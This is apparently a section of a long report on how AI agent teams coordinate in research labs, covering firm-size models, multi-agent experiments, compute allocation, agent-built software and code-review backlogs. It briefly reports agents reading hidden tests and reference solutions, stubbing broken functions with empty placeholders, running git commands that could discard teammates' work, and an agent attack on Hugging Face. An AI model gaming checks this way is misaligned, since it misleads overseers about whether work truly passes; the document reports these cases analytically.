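Shared training, complete records and the absence of separate careers are good reasons to expect copies of one AI model to coordinate more easily than people, but they don't remove every source of difficulty. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, give two reasons why large organizations become less efficient: they cannot replicate scarce people such as good managers, and their lines of communication multiply. A laboratory could copy its best AI manager, but the copies would still have to communicate.

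Imas and colleagues model how the size of the saving affects firms. They represent coordination ability as a single number. When it is below 1, every firm has a best size, but when it is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

### The best size of a firm

In the illustrative version of the model, a firm with m workers produces this much per worker:

F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y∗ × 1/(1+m)

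F is the firm's total output, L is its competence at the tasks themselves, φ sets how much it gains by dividing the work, and y∗ is the average coordination ability of its workers.

Each factor after L describes an effect of growth. Dividing the work raises output quickly in a small firm and then levels off, because a job can be split into only so many parts. The factor (1+m)^y∗ represents workers building on one another's results. But each worker has limited attention to spread over more colleagues, so the formula ends by dividing by 1+m.

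The last two factors combine into (1+m)^(y∗−1), which shrinks as the firm grows if y∗ is below 1. Output per worker therefore rises at first and later falls. The peak is where the slope of the formula's logarithm is zero:

φ/(1+m)² − (1−y∗)/(1+m) = 0

This gives 1+m = φ/(1−y∗), so the best size is

m∗ = φ/(1−y∗) − 1

L has dropped out, which is why greater competence leaves the best size unchanged.

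Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75 and give most of their human workers a coordination ability of 0.75, which makes the best size six. The table also applies the formula to higher values, with L set to 1. For comparison, a person with a coordination ability of 0.75 working alone produces 2.0.

| Coordination ability (y∗) | Best size (m∗) | Output per worker at best size | Output per worker in a firm of 1,000 |
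|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Raising coordination ability from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best firm 29 times larger, but makes its workers only about twice as productive. The productivity gain is much greater for an organization that has to be large anyway. In a firm of 1,000 workers, output per worker rises from 1.0 to 5.4.

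An AI laboratory may be in that position, because the contributors to a frontier training run have to agree on one model, whereas twelve programmers can split into two firms of six and sell separate products. Total output also keeps rising beyond the best size, roughly as m to the power y∗ in a very large firm. Doubling a large workforce with a coordination ability of 0.75 therefore raises output by about 68 percent, which a laboratory in a hurry might accept.

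If y∗ is exactly 1, there is no best size, and output per worker rises toward a ceiling of about 5.75 times L. Above 1 there is no ceiling, because workers gain more from their colleagues' results than they lose by dividing their attention. Imas and colleagues call such AI supercooperative and expect one giant AI firm to take over any market with enough demand. If coordination then improved further, that firm could start to shrink, since fewer agents could meet the demand.

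They describe the formula as "a little 'ad hoc'" and call it an empirical question whether and when AI will cross the threshold. Their general model keeps the threshold without relying on this formula, but the sizes in the table depend on it. The best size is also very sensitive near 1, tripling between 0.97 and 0.99. Imas and colleagues point out that an improvement too small for any benchmark to detect could therefore reorganize an industry.

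The model also treats coordination ability as a property of the workers, whereas Thompson's kinds of dependence are properties of the work. The same agents might lose almost nothing to coordination on pooled work and a great deal on reciprocal work, so any measured value of coordination ability depends partly on the tasks in the experiment.

### Teams that had to share a specification

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages and file operations of AI coding teams in 1,902 runs. Most teams had one to eight agents, and the largest had sixteen. Every agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, so teammates were literal copies of one another.

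The teams worked on two kinds of task. In the first, Destefanis and Aste split the specification of a small order-processing program into four parts, such as the rules for a valid order and the calculation of discounts, and distributed the parts without telling the agents who had which. In the second, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a longer calculation, and the team had to agree on how the steps would fit together. Destefanis and Aste then graded the finished program with a fixed set of tests.

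In smaller teams, the number of direct messages grew nearly with the square of team size, as Brooks's n(n−1)/2 would suggest. Much of that growth came from introductions at the start of each run, and it leveled off in the largest teams as agents began to broadcast messages to everyone. Direct messaging also depended on the task. When sixteen agents were each responsible for one step of a sixteen-step calculation, each had a direct-message link with fewer than one of its fifteen teammates on average.

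Requiring eight-agent teams to coordinate through shared files replaced some of their conversation and cut the text they generated by about 42 percent on the divided specification. The same requirement added work on the chained calculation, where teams already coordinated mostly through files. These results modestly support using common records in an AI-native laboratory.

A laboratory can create another agent in seconds, but an agent with nothing to do may still take up its teammates' time. When eight agents worked on the four-part specification, the four that held no part sent 62 percent of the messages. They averaged 13.7 messages each, against 8.4 for the agents that held a part, because they had to ask others for everything.

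The clearest failure was in an eight-step invoice calculation with one agent per step. The team had to decide whether to round at every step or once at the end. All ten runs failed over this question, although the agents discussed it in every run. The decision fell between two agents' steps, and neither agent was responsible for it. Although the agents had identical weights, they either didn't reach the same answer or didn't act on it. A change to 8-bit arithmetic would raise similar questions, such as where in the calculation to return to 16 bits.

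This experiment deliberately hid the specification from its agents, which an AI-native laboratory would probably not do. Agents that could read the whole specification would need far fewer messages, though someone would still have to settle any questions it left open.

The success rates in the main runs are also unreliable because agents could find and read the hidden tests and the reference solution. Destefanis and Aste ran 244 more trials with decoys in place of those files. The agents looked for them in four fifths of the trials, but the findings about shared files held. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator again neither made it a center of communication nor reliably improved success.

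### Self-chosen roles in a fixed order

A coordinator has more effect if it assigns the work. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared ways of organizing agents, using eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and about 25,000 task runs. The tasks were synthetic exercises, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. Another AI model scored the answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

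The table gives the results of a pilot with eight agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1-mini.

| Protocol | How the agents divide the work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others then work at the same time | 0.64 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns in a fixed order, see the finished work so far and choose their own roles | 0.72 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices at the same time | 0.51 |
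| Shared | Agents choose at the same time, knowing only who did what in earlier tasks | 0.50 |

With sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential protocol scored 0.875, 14 percent higher than the coordinator's 0.767. The gain was about 12 percent for two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina presents this as self-organization outperforming a designed hierarchy, but the agents did not choose the order in which they worked, and the protocol with the most freedom did worst because agents duplicated one another's roles. She attributes the sequential protocol's success to agents seeing completed work rather than plans or intentions.

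The better answers take longer, because agents that work in a fixed order cannot work in parallel. If every turn took ten minutes, sixteen agents would need 160 minutes. With a coordinator who plans first and then has everyone else work at the same time, they would need 20. For a laboratory that uses many agents to save time, a 14 percent gain in quality may not be worth waiting eight times as long. Dochkina suggests that agents could take turns in batches, but leaves this for later work.

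Other results suggest that agents avoid some of the coordination problems that people have. Agents switched specialties between tasks without retraining, and teams of eight used 5,006 different role names during the experiment. When Dochkina removed agents from a team of 32, or swapped a quarter of them for another model, quality recovered within one iteration, whereas Brooks's newcomers needed a month of training. But the replacement agents probably had much less to catch up on in these short synthetic tasks than they would in a real project.

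Adding agents did not lower scores on easy tasks. Teams of 64 scored 0.964 and teams of 256 scored 0.967, a difference that chance could easily explain. But about 45 percent of the agents in the largest teams took no part, and scores so close to the maximum left little room for improvement. On the hardest tasks, in which a chief executive, lawyers and a finance chief might want conflicting things, teams of 32 and 64 scored only 0.614. Real projects are also harder to finish. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a web browser built by a swarm at the coding company Cursor "fell far short of polished software."

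### What another agent adds

Neither experiment gave human teams the same work, so they can't show whether copies coordinate with less overhead than people. The closest thing to a comparison uses the parallelization exponent λ, where research output grows as (number of workers) to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the output, and if it is lower, each extra worker adds less than the one before.

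Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated in 2026 that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. At those values, a hundred agents would produce 10 to 25 times as much as one. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports the estimate and Ord's comment that it is "very much in line with estimates from economists" for human teams. If Ord is right, these agents lose about the same share of their potential output to working together as people do, even though each message takes them seconds.

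For very large firms, λ plays the same role as y∗ in the formula for output per worker. Ord's range would put the agents well below the threshold of 1. The range is also below the 0.75 that Imas and colleagues give to human specialists, but they chose that figure for illustration, so the comparison is not evidence that people coordinate better. Imas and colleagues also say that Ord's estimate probably understates the value of agent teams, because it does not count the benefit of finishing sooner.

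Whether extra agents help or hurt depends on the task. Imas and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and colleagues (2025) that adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. Teams without coordination also amplified errors from earlier steps by up to 17.2 times. Extra agents add handoffs to sequential work but cannot do it in parallel. An AI-native laboratory could give the whole sequence to one agent, but it would then gain nothing from being able to copy agents.

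Imas and colleagues also cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. The causes included agents working at cross-purposes, context lost in handoffs and poor checking. The preprint first appeared in March 2025, so its failure rates are a poor guide to later models. The causes are more likely to have persisted, since the agents in the invoice experiment failed in much the same way a year later.

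Newer evidence suggests that a larger team mostly saves time. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 5.5 model found that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. With two hours, a team of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. Naam similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents can solve many problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether.

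By contrast, a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley, which Understanding AI also describes, found that teams scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time and resources. Only a team could finish one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, and some AI research fits that description. The paper tested few cases, but its results suggest that teams may offer benefits beyond speed.

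Running more agents also takes more computing power, which a laboratory could instead use to let one agent reason for longer. Imas and colleagues cite work by Ord and others in which adding agents brought roughly half the gain of longer reasoning. On those figures, a laboratory short of chips should extend the reasoning first and add agents when it can't wait for a longer run.

### Learning to work together

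Developers trained earlier reasoning models to work alone, which could explain much of this poor performance. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in June 2025 that AI systems were still like cavemen, isolated and without a civilization. In a September 2026 interview with Patel, he said that the models had tended to work alone and that messages from other agents had interrupted their reasoning.

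OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and rewards for achieving goals together. Brown called this very difficult. As Imas and colleagues summarize his account, the training easily collapses into a local minimum in which the agents work independently instead of dividing the labor. Training has trouble leaving a local minimum because every small change makes the results worse. Independent work could be such a state if an agent's first messages only distract teammates that have not yet learned to use them. Senders and recipients would then have to change at the same time for cooperation to improve the results.

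On this reading, extra agents add little because the training method is immature, and the method shows signs of improving. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says multi-agent training is probably why the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were so coherent. For its Kimi K2.5 model, the Chinese company Moonshot instead trained only the agent that creates and directs the others, which avoids having every agent learn at once, according to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*. Moonshot's main claim was that the method cut delay by a factor of 4.5, so this too is evidence of speed.

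Model quality may also matter. In one of Dochkina's comparisons, letting agents choose their roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. She infers that self-organization works only above a certain level of ability. Two models and such small differences are weak evidence for a threshold, but they suggest that results from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones.

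Brown is cautious about what teams of agents have achieved. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown told Patel that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and gave most of it to the strength of the underlying model. A thousand agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not paid for the experiment needed to find out. He did not expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he didn't rule out a threefold speedup.

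Brown's estimate is hard to interpret because making a result possible is different from reaching it sooner. One agent might have found the same proof after a very long time, in which case the swarm added little to the mathematics but greatly sped it up. A laboratory racing its competitors would care about both the result and how soon it arrived.

### Shared blind spots

Lambert argued that copies of a model all overlook the same approaches, and the repeated recipes in *ResearchGym* suggest this too. If so, better training might not help, because the copies could communicate perfectly and still gain little from it.

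*Organizing Intelligence* uses illustrative firms to show how much difference variety in workers' skills can make. A coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding and writing skills, so it stays low if either average is low. A team of only coders has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. In a firm of six, switching from all coders to the equal mix raises output per worker from 5.0 to 13.8 with no change in coordination ability.

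Copying cannot produce this gain, because a thousand copies have the same average skills as one. In the model, shared weaknesses limit competence but do not affect coordination ability. Researchers who measured only how output grew with team size could easily confuse shared weaknesses with poor coordination, since redundant agents and agents that communicate badly both add little.

Shared errors also weaken the checks that agents perform on one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent misses 20 percent of the flaws in a proposed change. If the misses were independent, three agents would all miss the same flaw only 0.8 percent of the time. But if the agents were copies, and half of the flaws each one missed were invisible to every copy, three copies would together miss just over 10 percent of the flaws, and a thousand copies would still miss at least 10 percent. Communication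 may even reinforce a shared error. This seems to have happened in the Hugging Face attack, where Imas and colleagues say the agents organized around false beliefs about how a test was graded.

A laboratory could mix different models, though it might lose the easy communication that identical weights are supposed to provide. That loss looks small for now, because current agents mostly communicate in text and files, which any capable model can read. Dochkina's teams also recovered quickly when another model replaced a quarter of their members. The loss would grow if copies began to exchange the numerical states inside their networks, as Patel imagines, because a model with different weights could not directly use them.

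The evidence that training matters is stronger than the evidence for a lasting limit. Developers have only recently begun to train agents together, which may partly explain the low estimates of λ. None of these experiments compares copies with a mixed team of equal ability, so none isolates the effect of shared blind spots. But no published result puts agent teams near the threshold of 1, and some of the losses, such as those in sequential planning, come from the tasks and would affect any workforce.

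Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows with the number of identical copies, with each copy's computing power fixed, and repeating this for successive generations of models. Testing mixed teams as well would help separate the explanations. If λ rose on the same tasks as developers improved multi-agent training, the present limit would look temporary. If λ stopped rising for copies but kept rising for mixed teams, shared blind spots would be the more likely cause. If it stopped at the same level for both, the limit would probably come from how the tasks depend on one another.

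## Whether shared code and computing power can be divided among agents

Some of the dependence between tasks comes from how an organization divides the work, and dividing it differently can remove that dependence. Software engineers do this by splitting programs into modules that interact only through fixed interfaces, as Parnas recommended. They also give each worker a separate copy of the files, so that unfinished changes don't conflict, and reject changes that fail automated tests.

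The model designers and low-level programmers keep giving each other new problems, which Thompson called reciprocal dependence. Suppose they agree that a layer will accept and return tables of numbers of a certain size and finish within two milliseconds, and they write tests for both requirements. The designers can then change the rest of the model while the programmers try a hundred versions of the layer's code, without consulting each other. If the laboratory did this for fifty components, fifty agents could work at once, and their work would become pooled, because combining it would mostly mean collecting the versions that passed.

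However, someone has to choose the interface before anyone knows which is best. If the programmers later discover that a different table size would run twice as fast, they can't use it without renegotiating the interface. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that shared interface standards reduce the coordination needed when the code behind them changes, but that building and maintaining an organization can be hard even when its external task is easy. Agents might at least make a bad interface easier to replace, since they can rewrite the dependent code in days.

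### What resists division

Better interfaces do not increase the supply of chips. According to The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), Google's researchers compete with its search and cloud businesses for the company's own AI chips. At Google DeepMind, access to computing power affects which projects researchers pursue and which leaders they align themselves with. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about how to allocate computing power. Aligning with a leader to get computing power is specific to humans, but agents would face the same shortage.

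More efficient experiments may not end the shortage either. In *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, says scarcity pushed his team to build more efficient models. But he expects efficiency to increase demand, because people find new uses for anything that becomes cheaper to run.

A large training run is also hard to divide because it commits the laboratory to a model size, a data mix, a number format and many other settings at once. If the laboratory discovers six weeks into a run that the data mix is bad, it cannot remove the effects from the weights the way a programmer can replace a bad function in a finished program. It has to correct course in the time remaining or start again.

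The choices also interact, as 8-bit arithmetic might with a higher learning rate. Suppose a laboratory has 40 candidate changes and can run 50 day-long trials at once. It can test each change separately in one day, but testing every pair takes 780 trials, or 16 days, and some problems might appear only when three changes are combined. The laboratory could find the harmful pairs with far fewer trials by assuming that most changes don't interact, but only if that assumption is correct.

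Other effects appear only in large runs. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller runs, predict how far a model's error will fall in a larger run, but not whether the model will be more useful, as Lambert noted in Interconnects. Much of the software around a training run, such as data tools and cluster management, has none of these problems, and agents could divide the work on it as they would on other software.

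### A thousand proposals for fifty places

Suppose a laboratory built around AI agents has ten teams of 100 agents. Each agent proposes an experiment for the next day, but the laboratory's computing cluster can run only 50. Even if all the agents are honest and want the same thing, none can tell whether its proposal belongs in the top 50 without information about the other 999. Ranking the proposals therefore requires coordination, even though no human is involved.

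Agents could rank the 1,000 proposals quickly. If reading a proposal took a minute, one agent would need about 17 hours to read them all, and twenty copies of it would need 50 minutes. The copies would then have to make their scores comparable. They would also have to consider the proposals together, because repeating an experiment adds little and some results are useful only in combination. Even with a fast ranking, 950 proposals would still be waiting.

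Suppose 50 of the proposals are worth running, with two teams having 17 each and the other eight having two each. A central planner could run all 50 if it recognized them, and it could remove duplicates. But it would know less about each experiment than the agent that proposed it, and agents whose rewards depended on getting machine time would have a reason to exaggerate. Sunehag thinks agents under a person or a lead agent can avoid having to find partners and negotiate roles, although routing and supervising tasks also take work.

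Fixed quotas would give each team five places, so nobody would need to compare proposals from different teams. If every team could identify its own best ideas, the two strong teams would run ten good experiments between them and the other teams would run sixteen, leaving 24 places for poor ones. The quota wastes almost half the cluster in this example, but it still does better than a planner who can recognize only 20 of the 50 good proposals.

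The third method is an internal price. Each team receives 100 credits a day, and the price of a place rises until the teams want exactly 50 places. If every team spent all its credits each day, the price would be 20 credits and each team would get five places, just as under the quota. The price helps only if teams can save. A team with two good ideas would spend 40 credits and keep 60, and after four such days it could afford 17 places on the fifth, for 340 credits. If the teams took turns needing 17 places, the laboratory would run all 50 good experiments every day without anyone reading all the proposals.

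That result depends on the teams having similar luck over time. If the same two teams had the best ideas every day, they would never save enough, and someone would have to give them larger budgets. Prices also work badly for results that everyone needs. Each team might wait for another to pay for a stability test, or two teams might pay for the same test.

A laboratory could instead charge its teams the price that outside customers pay. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports that Google rents the chips its researchers want to customers including Anthropic, a direct competitor. Catanzaro's requests at Nvidia sometimes fail because the chips "are sold." The outside price measures what the company gives up by keeping a chip, but the value of an uncertain experiment is much harder to measure. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher quoted by The Star, says that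 competing with a paying customer is "a tough position" for someone with a speculative project.

Quotas can also fail if nobody enforces them. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share and got far less through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Agents could apply a quota exactly, but only while the people with authority over the budget left it unchanged.

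### Three projects that agents built

Three software projects show how much a good division of work can achieve. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) reports on agents' attempt to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, from scratch. Agents at Cursor built a web browser, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and, at greater length, in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The compiler and browser date from early 2026, and the Bun port from May.

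| | Bun port | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | About 64 | 16 | Several hundred |
| Duration | 11 days | Two weeks | About a week |
| Cost | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | No dollar figure; trillions of tokens |
| Code | About 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Human role | One engineer planned the port, watched the agents and corrected their procedures | One researcher designed the tests and the system that ran the agents | Engineers designed the system and rewrote its instructions between runs |
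| Main failures | 19 known regressions, since fixed | Inefficient output; new features often broke old ones | Imperfect code, not meant for outside use; an early design that could not grow |

All three authors work for companies that sell coding agents, so they had a reason to want good results. But they also report many failures in detail, which makes their accounts more useful.

The work of rewriting Bun was easy to divide because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Agents could translate its 1,448 files separately. Its tests, with more than a million checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns so that every agent would have the same conventions. He tried the procedure on three files first.

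The agents still interfered with one another. Within the first two minutes of the full run, some had used git, the tool that tracks changes to code, to run commands that could hide or discard other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands. He didn't have the disk space to give each agent its own copy of the project, so he used four copies, with sixteen agents on each.

Sumner also wanted to split the program into about 100 separately compiled units, called crates. The old code had circular dependencies, so agents first had to work out where each piece belonged. Fixing these dependencies exposed about 16,000 errors, which the agents could divide by crate. Some agents replaced the broken functions with empty placeholders until Sumner revised the reviewers' instructions. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the whole port.

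The sixteen agents building the C compiler could divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing. Each agent claimed a different test by writing a small file with the task's name. This stopped working when they tried to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so fifteen of them added nothing.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. His system compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the selected files, and the system could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let agents fix different bugs in different files. Afterwards, Carlini still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and a laboratory would have to do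 the same with changes to a training run.

**Cursor's browser project** used the most agents and had the most trouble organizing them. In Lin's first design, agents with equal roles recorded their tasks in a shared file and locked it while they made changes. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered one task, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file. The two teams also used different models, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

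Lin replaced this system with planners, which divide up the goal, and workers, which each complete one task without talking to other workers. He then added an agent to combine everyone's changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. Requiring every change to be completely correct caused similar delays, because one small error could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin's team accepted a small, steady number of errors and suggested fixing them before a release. In a later run, splitting the browser into self-contained crates cut compile time and increased output severalfold.

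Observers disagreed about what the browser proved. Cursor wanted to know whether agents could work together for days without losing track of the task, and Fortune (2026) reported that the answer was "mostly yes." embedding-shape objected in *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* that Cursor had implied success without enough evidence. The agents had published web standards to guide them, but Lin doesn't mention checking their work against a reference browser, as the compiler was checked against GCC. The browser's million lines of code are therefore weaker evidence than Bun's, which had to pass the project's old tests on six platforms before Sumner merged them.

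### What frontier training has instead of a reference program

Some of an AI laboratory's work resembles the Bun port. For example, an agent that rewrites low-level code for a new chip can compare the new code's output with that of the slower version it replaces. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used programming languages and compiler tools, reviewed Carlini's compiler and concluded that AI is taking over rewriting and translation while design and stewardship become more important. Building a better frontier model is more than translation, because the previous model provides a baseline for comparison but doesn't specify what its successor should be.

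A laboratory could still imitate Carlini's use of GCC. It would start with the recipe for its last successful model, add a random selection of the proposed changes and see whether training went wrong. If it did, the laboratory would remove some changes and try again. Agents could then investigate different failures in parallel, much as they did with the kernel.

Each attempt costs far more in a frontier training run than in a software port. Sumner's port went through 135 builds that ran tests. Most failed on at least one platform, and each failure gave the agents a new list of things to fix. No laboratory could afford 135 frontier runs to find a bad combination of settings. A laboratory also can't tolerate errors and plan to fix them later, as Cursor did, because an error in the recipe affects everything the model learns after that point. It has to do most of its testing on small models,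 where trials are cheap enough for many agents to run their own, and accept that some of the results won't hold in the full run.

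## Whether checking results can keep pace with producing them

When agents can each run their own small trials, a laboratory gets many more results and has to decide which to trust. Suppose its staff write 100 code changes a week and it has just enough reviewers to read them all. If agents raise output eightfold and the laboratory doubles its review capacity, 800 changes arrive each week, reviewers read 200, and the backlog grows by 600. After ten weeks, 6,000 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 30 weeks if reviewers take them in order. Corrected changes also need review, so if reviewers send back a fifth of everything they read, 800 changes need 1,000 reviews.

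The laboratory could slow its agents to match its reviewers, but it would then produce only twice as much as before. Otherwise, at least three quarters of the changes would go unread by a human, or each would get a quarter of the usual attention. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code with Claude.

### When reviewers fall behind

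A mid-sized software company shows how such a queue can develop. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each of them merged per month. They reached the target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

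| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company automated review and also skipped some of it. Human reviewers commented on 21 percent of the larger number of pull requests, about 1.7 times as many as before, so the total amount of careful human review did not fall. But the number that no human reviewer commented on rose about fourfold.

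Careful review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took about 63 hours or more. That cutoff peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company reduced its overall delays by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

The researchers see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. Perhaps much of the old human review had added little, as people who favor AI-native organizations might expect. But the researchers warn that these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. A software company can also undo a bad change, which a laboratory often cannot do in the middle of a training run.

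The study is better evidence about output than about review. He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how their coworkers' output changed over the same months, and estimate that AI raised each user's output about 1.5-fold. They had no such comparison for the company's review practices, so they only describe how those changed. The company had no limits on its AI budget, which makes it an unusually favorable case.

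*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Agents explain only part of the gap between the two rates, because these contributors' changes were already reviewed less often in early 2024.

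Gains shrink further between an approved change and a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With every kind of tool up to autonomous agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits (bundles of related changes), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

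From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero neither can replace the other at all. A simple version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 at first, and give them equal weight:

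output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Eight times as much code with no extra human effort raises output by only 26 percent, and even unlimited code would hardly raise it further. If effective human effort also doubled, output would be 2.5 times its original level. Under these assumptions, a tool that let each person check twice as much would raise output far more than another increase in code.

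Checking is only one possible reason for the small rise in releases. A release can contain more changes than before, and developers may see no reason to publish more often. Weak demand may also have limited releases, since total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The developers they studied mostly worked in organizations designed for people, so the study measures the bottleneck that an AI-native laboratory would try to remove but does not show whether such a laboratory could remove it.

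### What a machine can check

A backlog need not grow if a machine can check work as fast as agents produce it. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. The test needs no reviewer, because a clock measures the speed and the checks reject broken code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

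Mathematics allows something similar, because an agent can write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and a computer can then verify every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove, and mathematicians have to understand a proof before they can use its ideas. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong, who led work on one of the company's mathematical agents, predicts "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

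Mechanical checks also use computing power. Eight times as many changes need about eight times as many test runs, and those runs may compete with experiments for the same cluster.

Anthropic's best case for automated research involved a problem with a numerical score. In April 2026, it reported giving a group of agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

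The agents went beyond routine engineering by proposing hypotheses, designing every experiment and sharing their findings. Their work is strong evidence that many agents can make progress without a person judging each step. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents had far more working time than the two researchers. Anthropic also says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People could tell from the score whether a method worked in the experiment, but they needed another, larger test to find out whether it worked more generally.

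Testing an answer can take much longer than proposing one. Google DeepMind describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked its Co-Scientist agent how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Within two days the agent returned five explanations. Its top-ranked explanation was the one his team had spent most of a decade working out but had not yet published. Penadés recognized the answer because his team had already done the experiments, but another laboratory would have had five plausible explanations to test. Experiments in AI research run on computers, so there is no wait for cells to grow, but the largest still take weeks.

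### What needs judgment

It is much harder to score whether a finding is general or worth building on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has drifted from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

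The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

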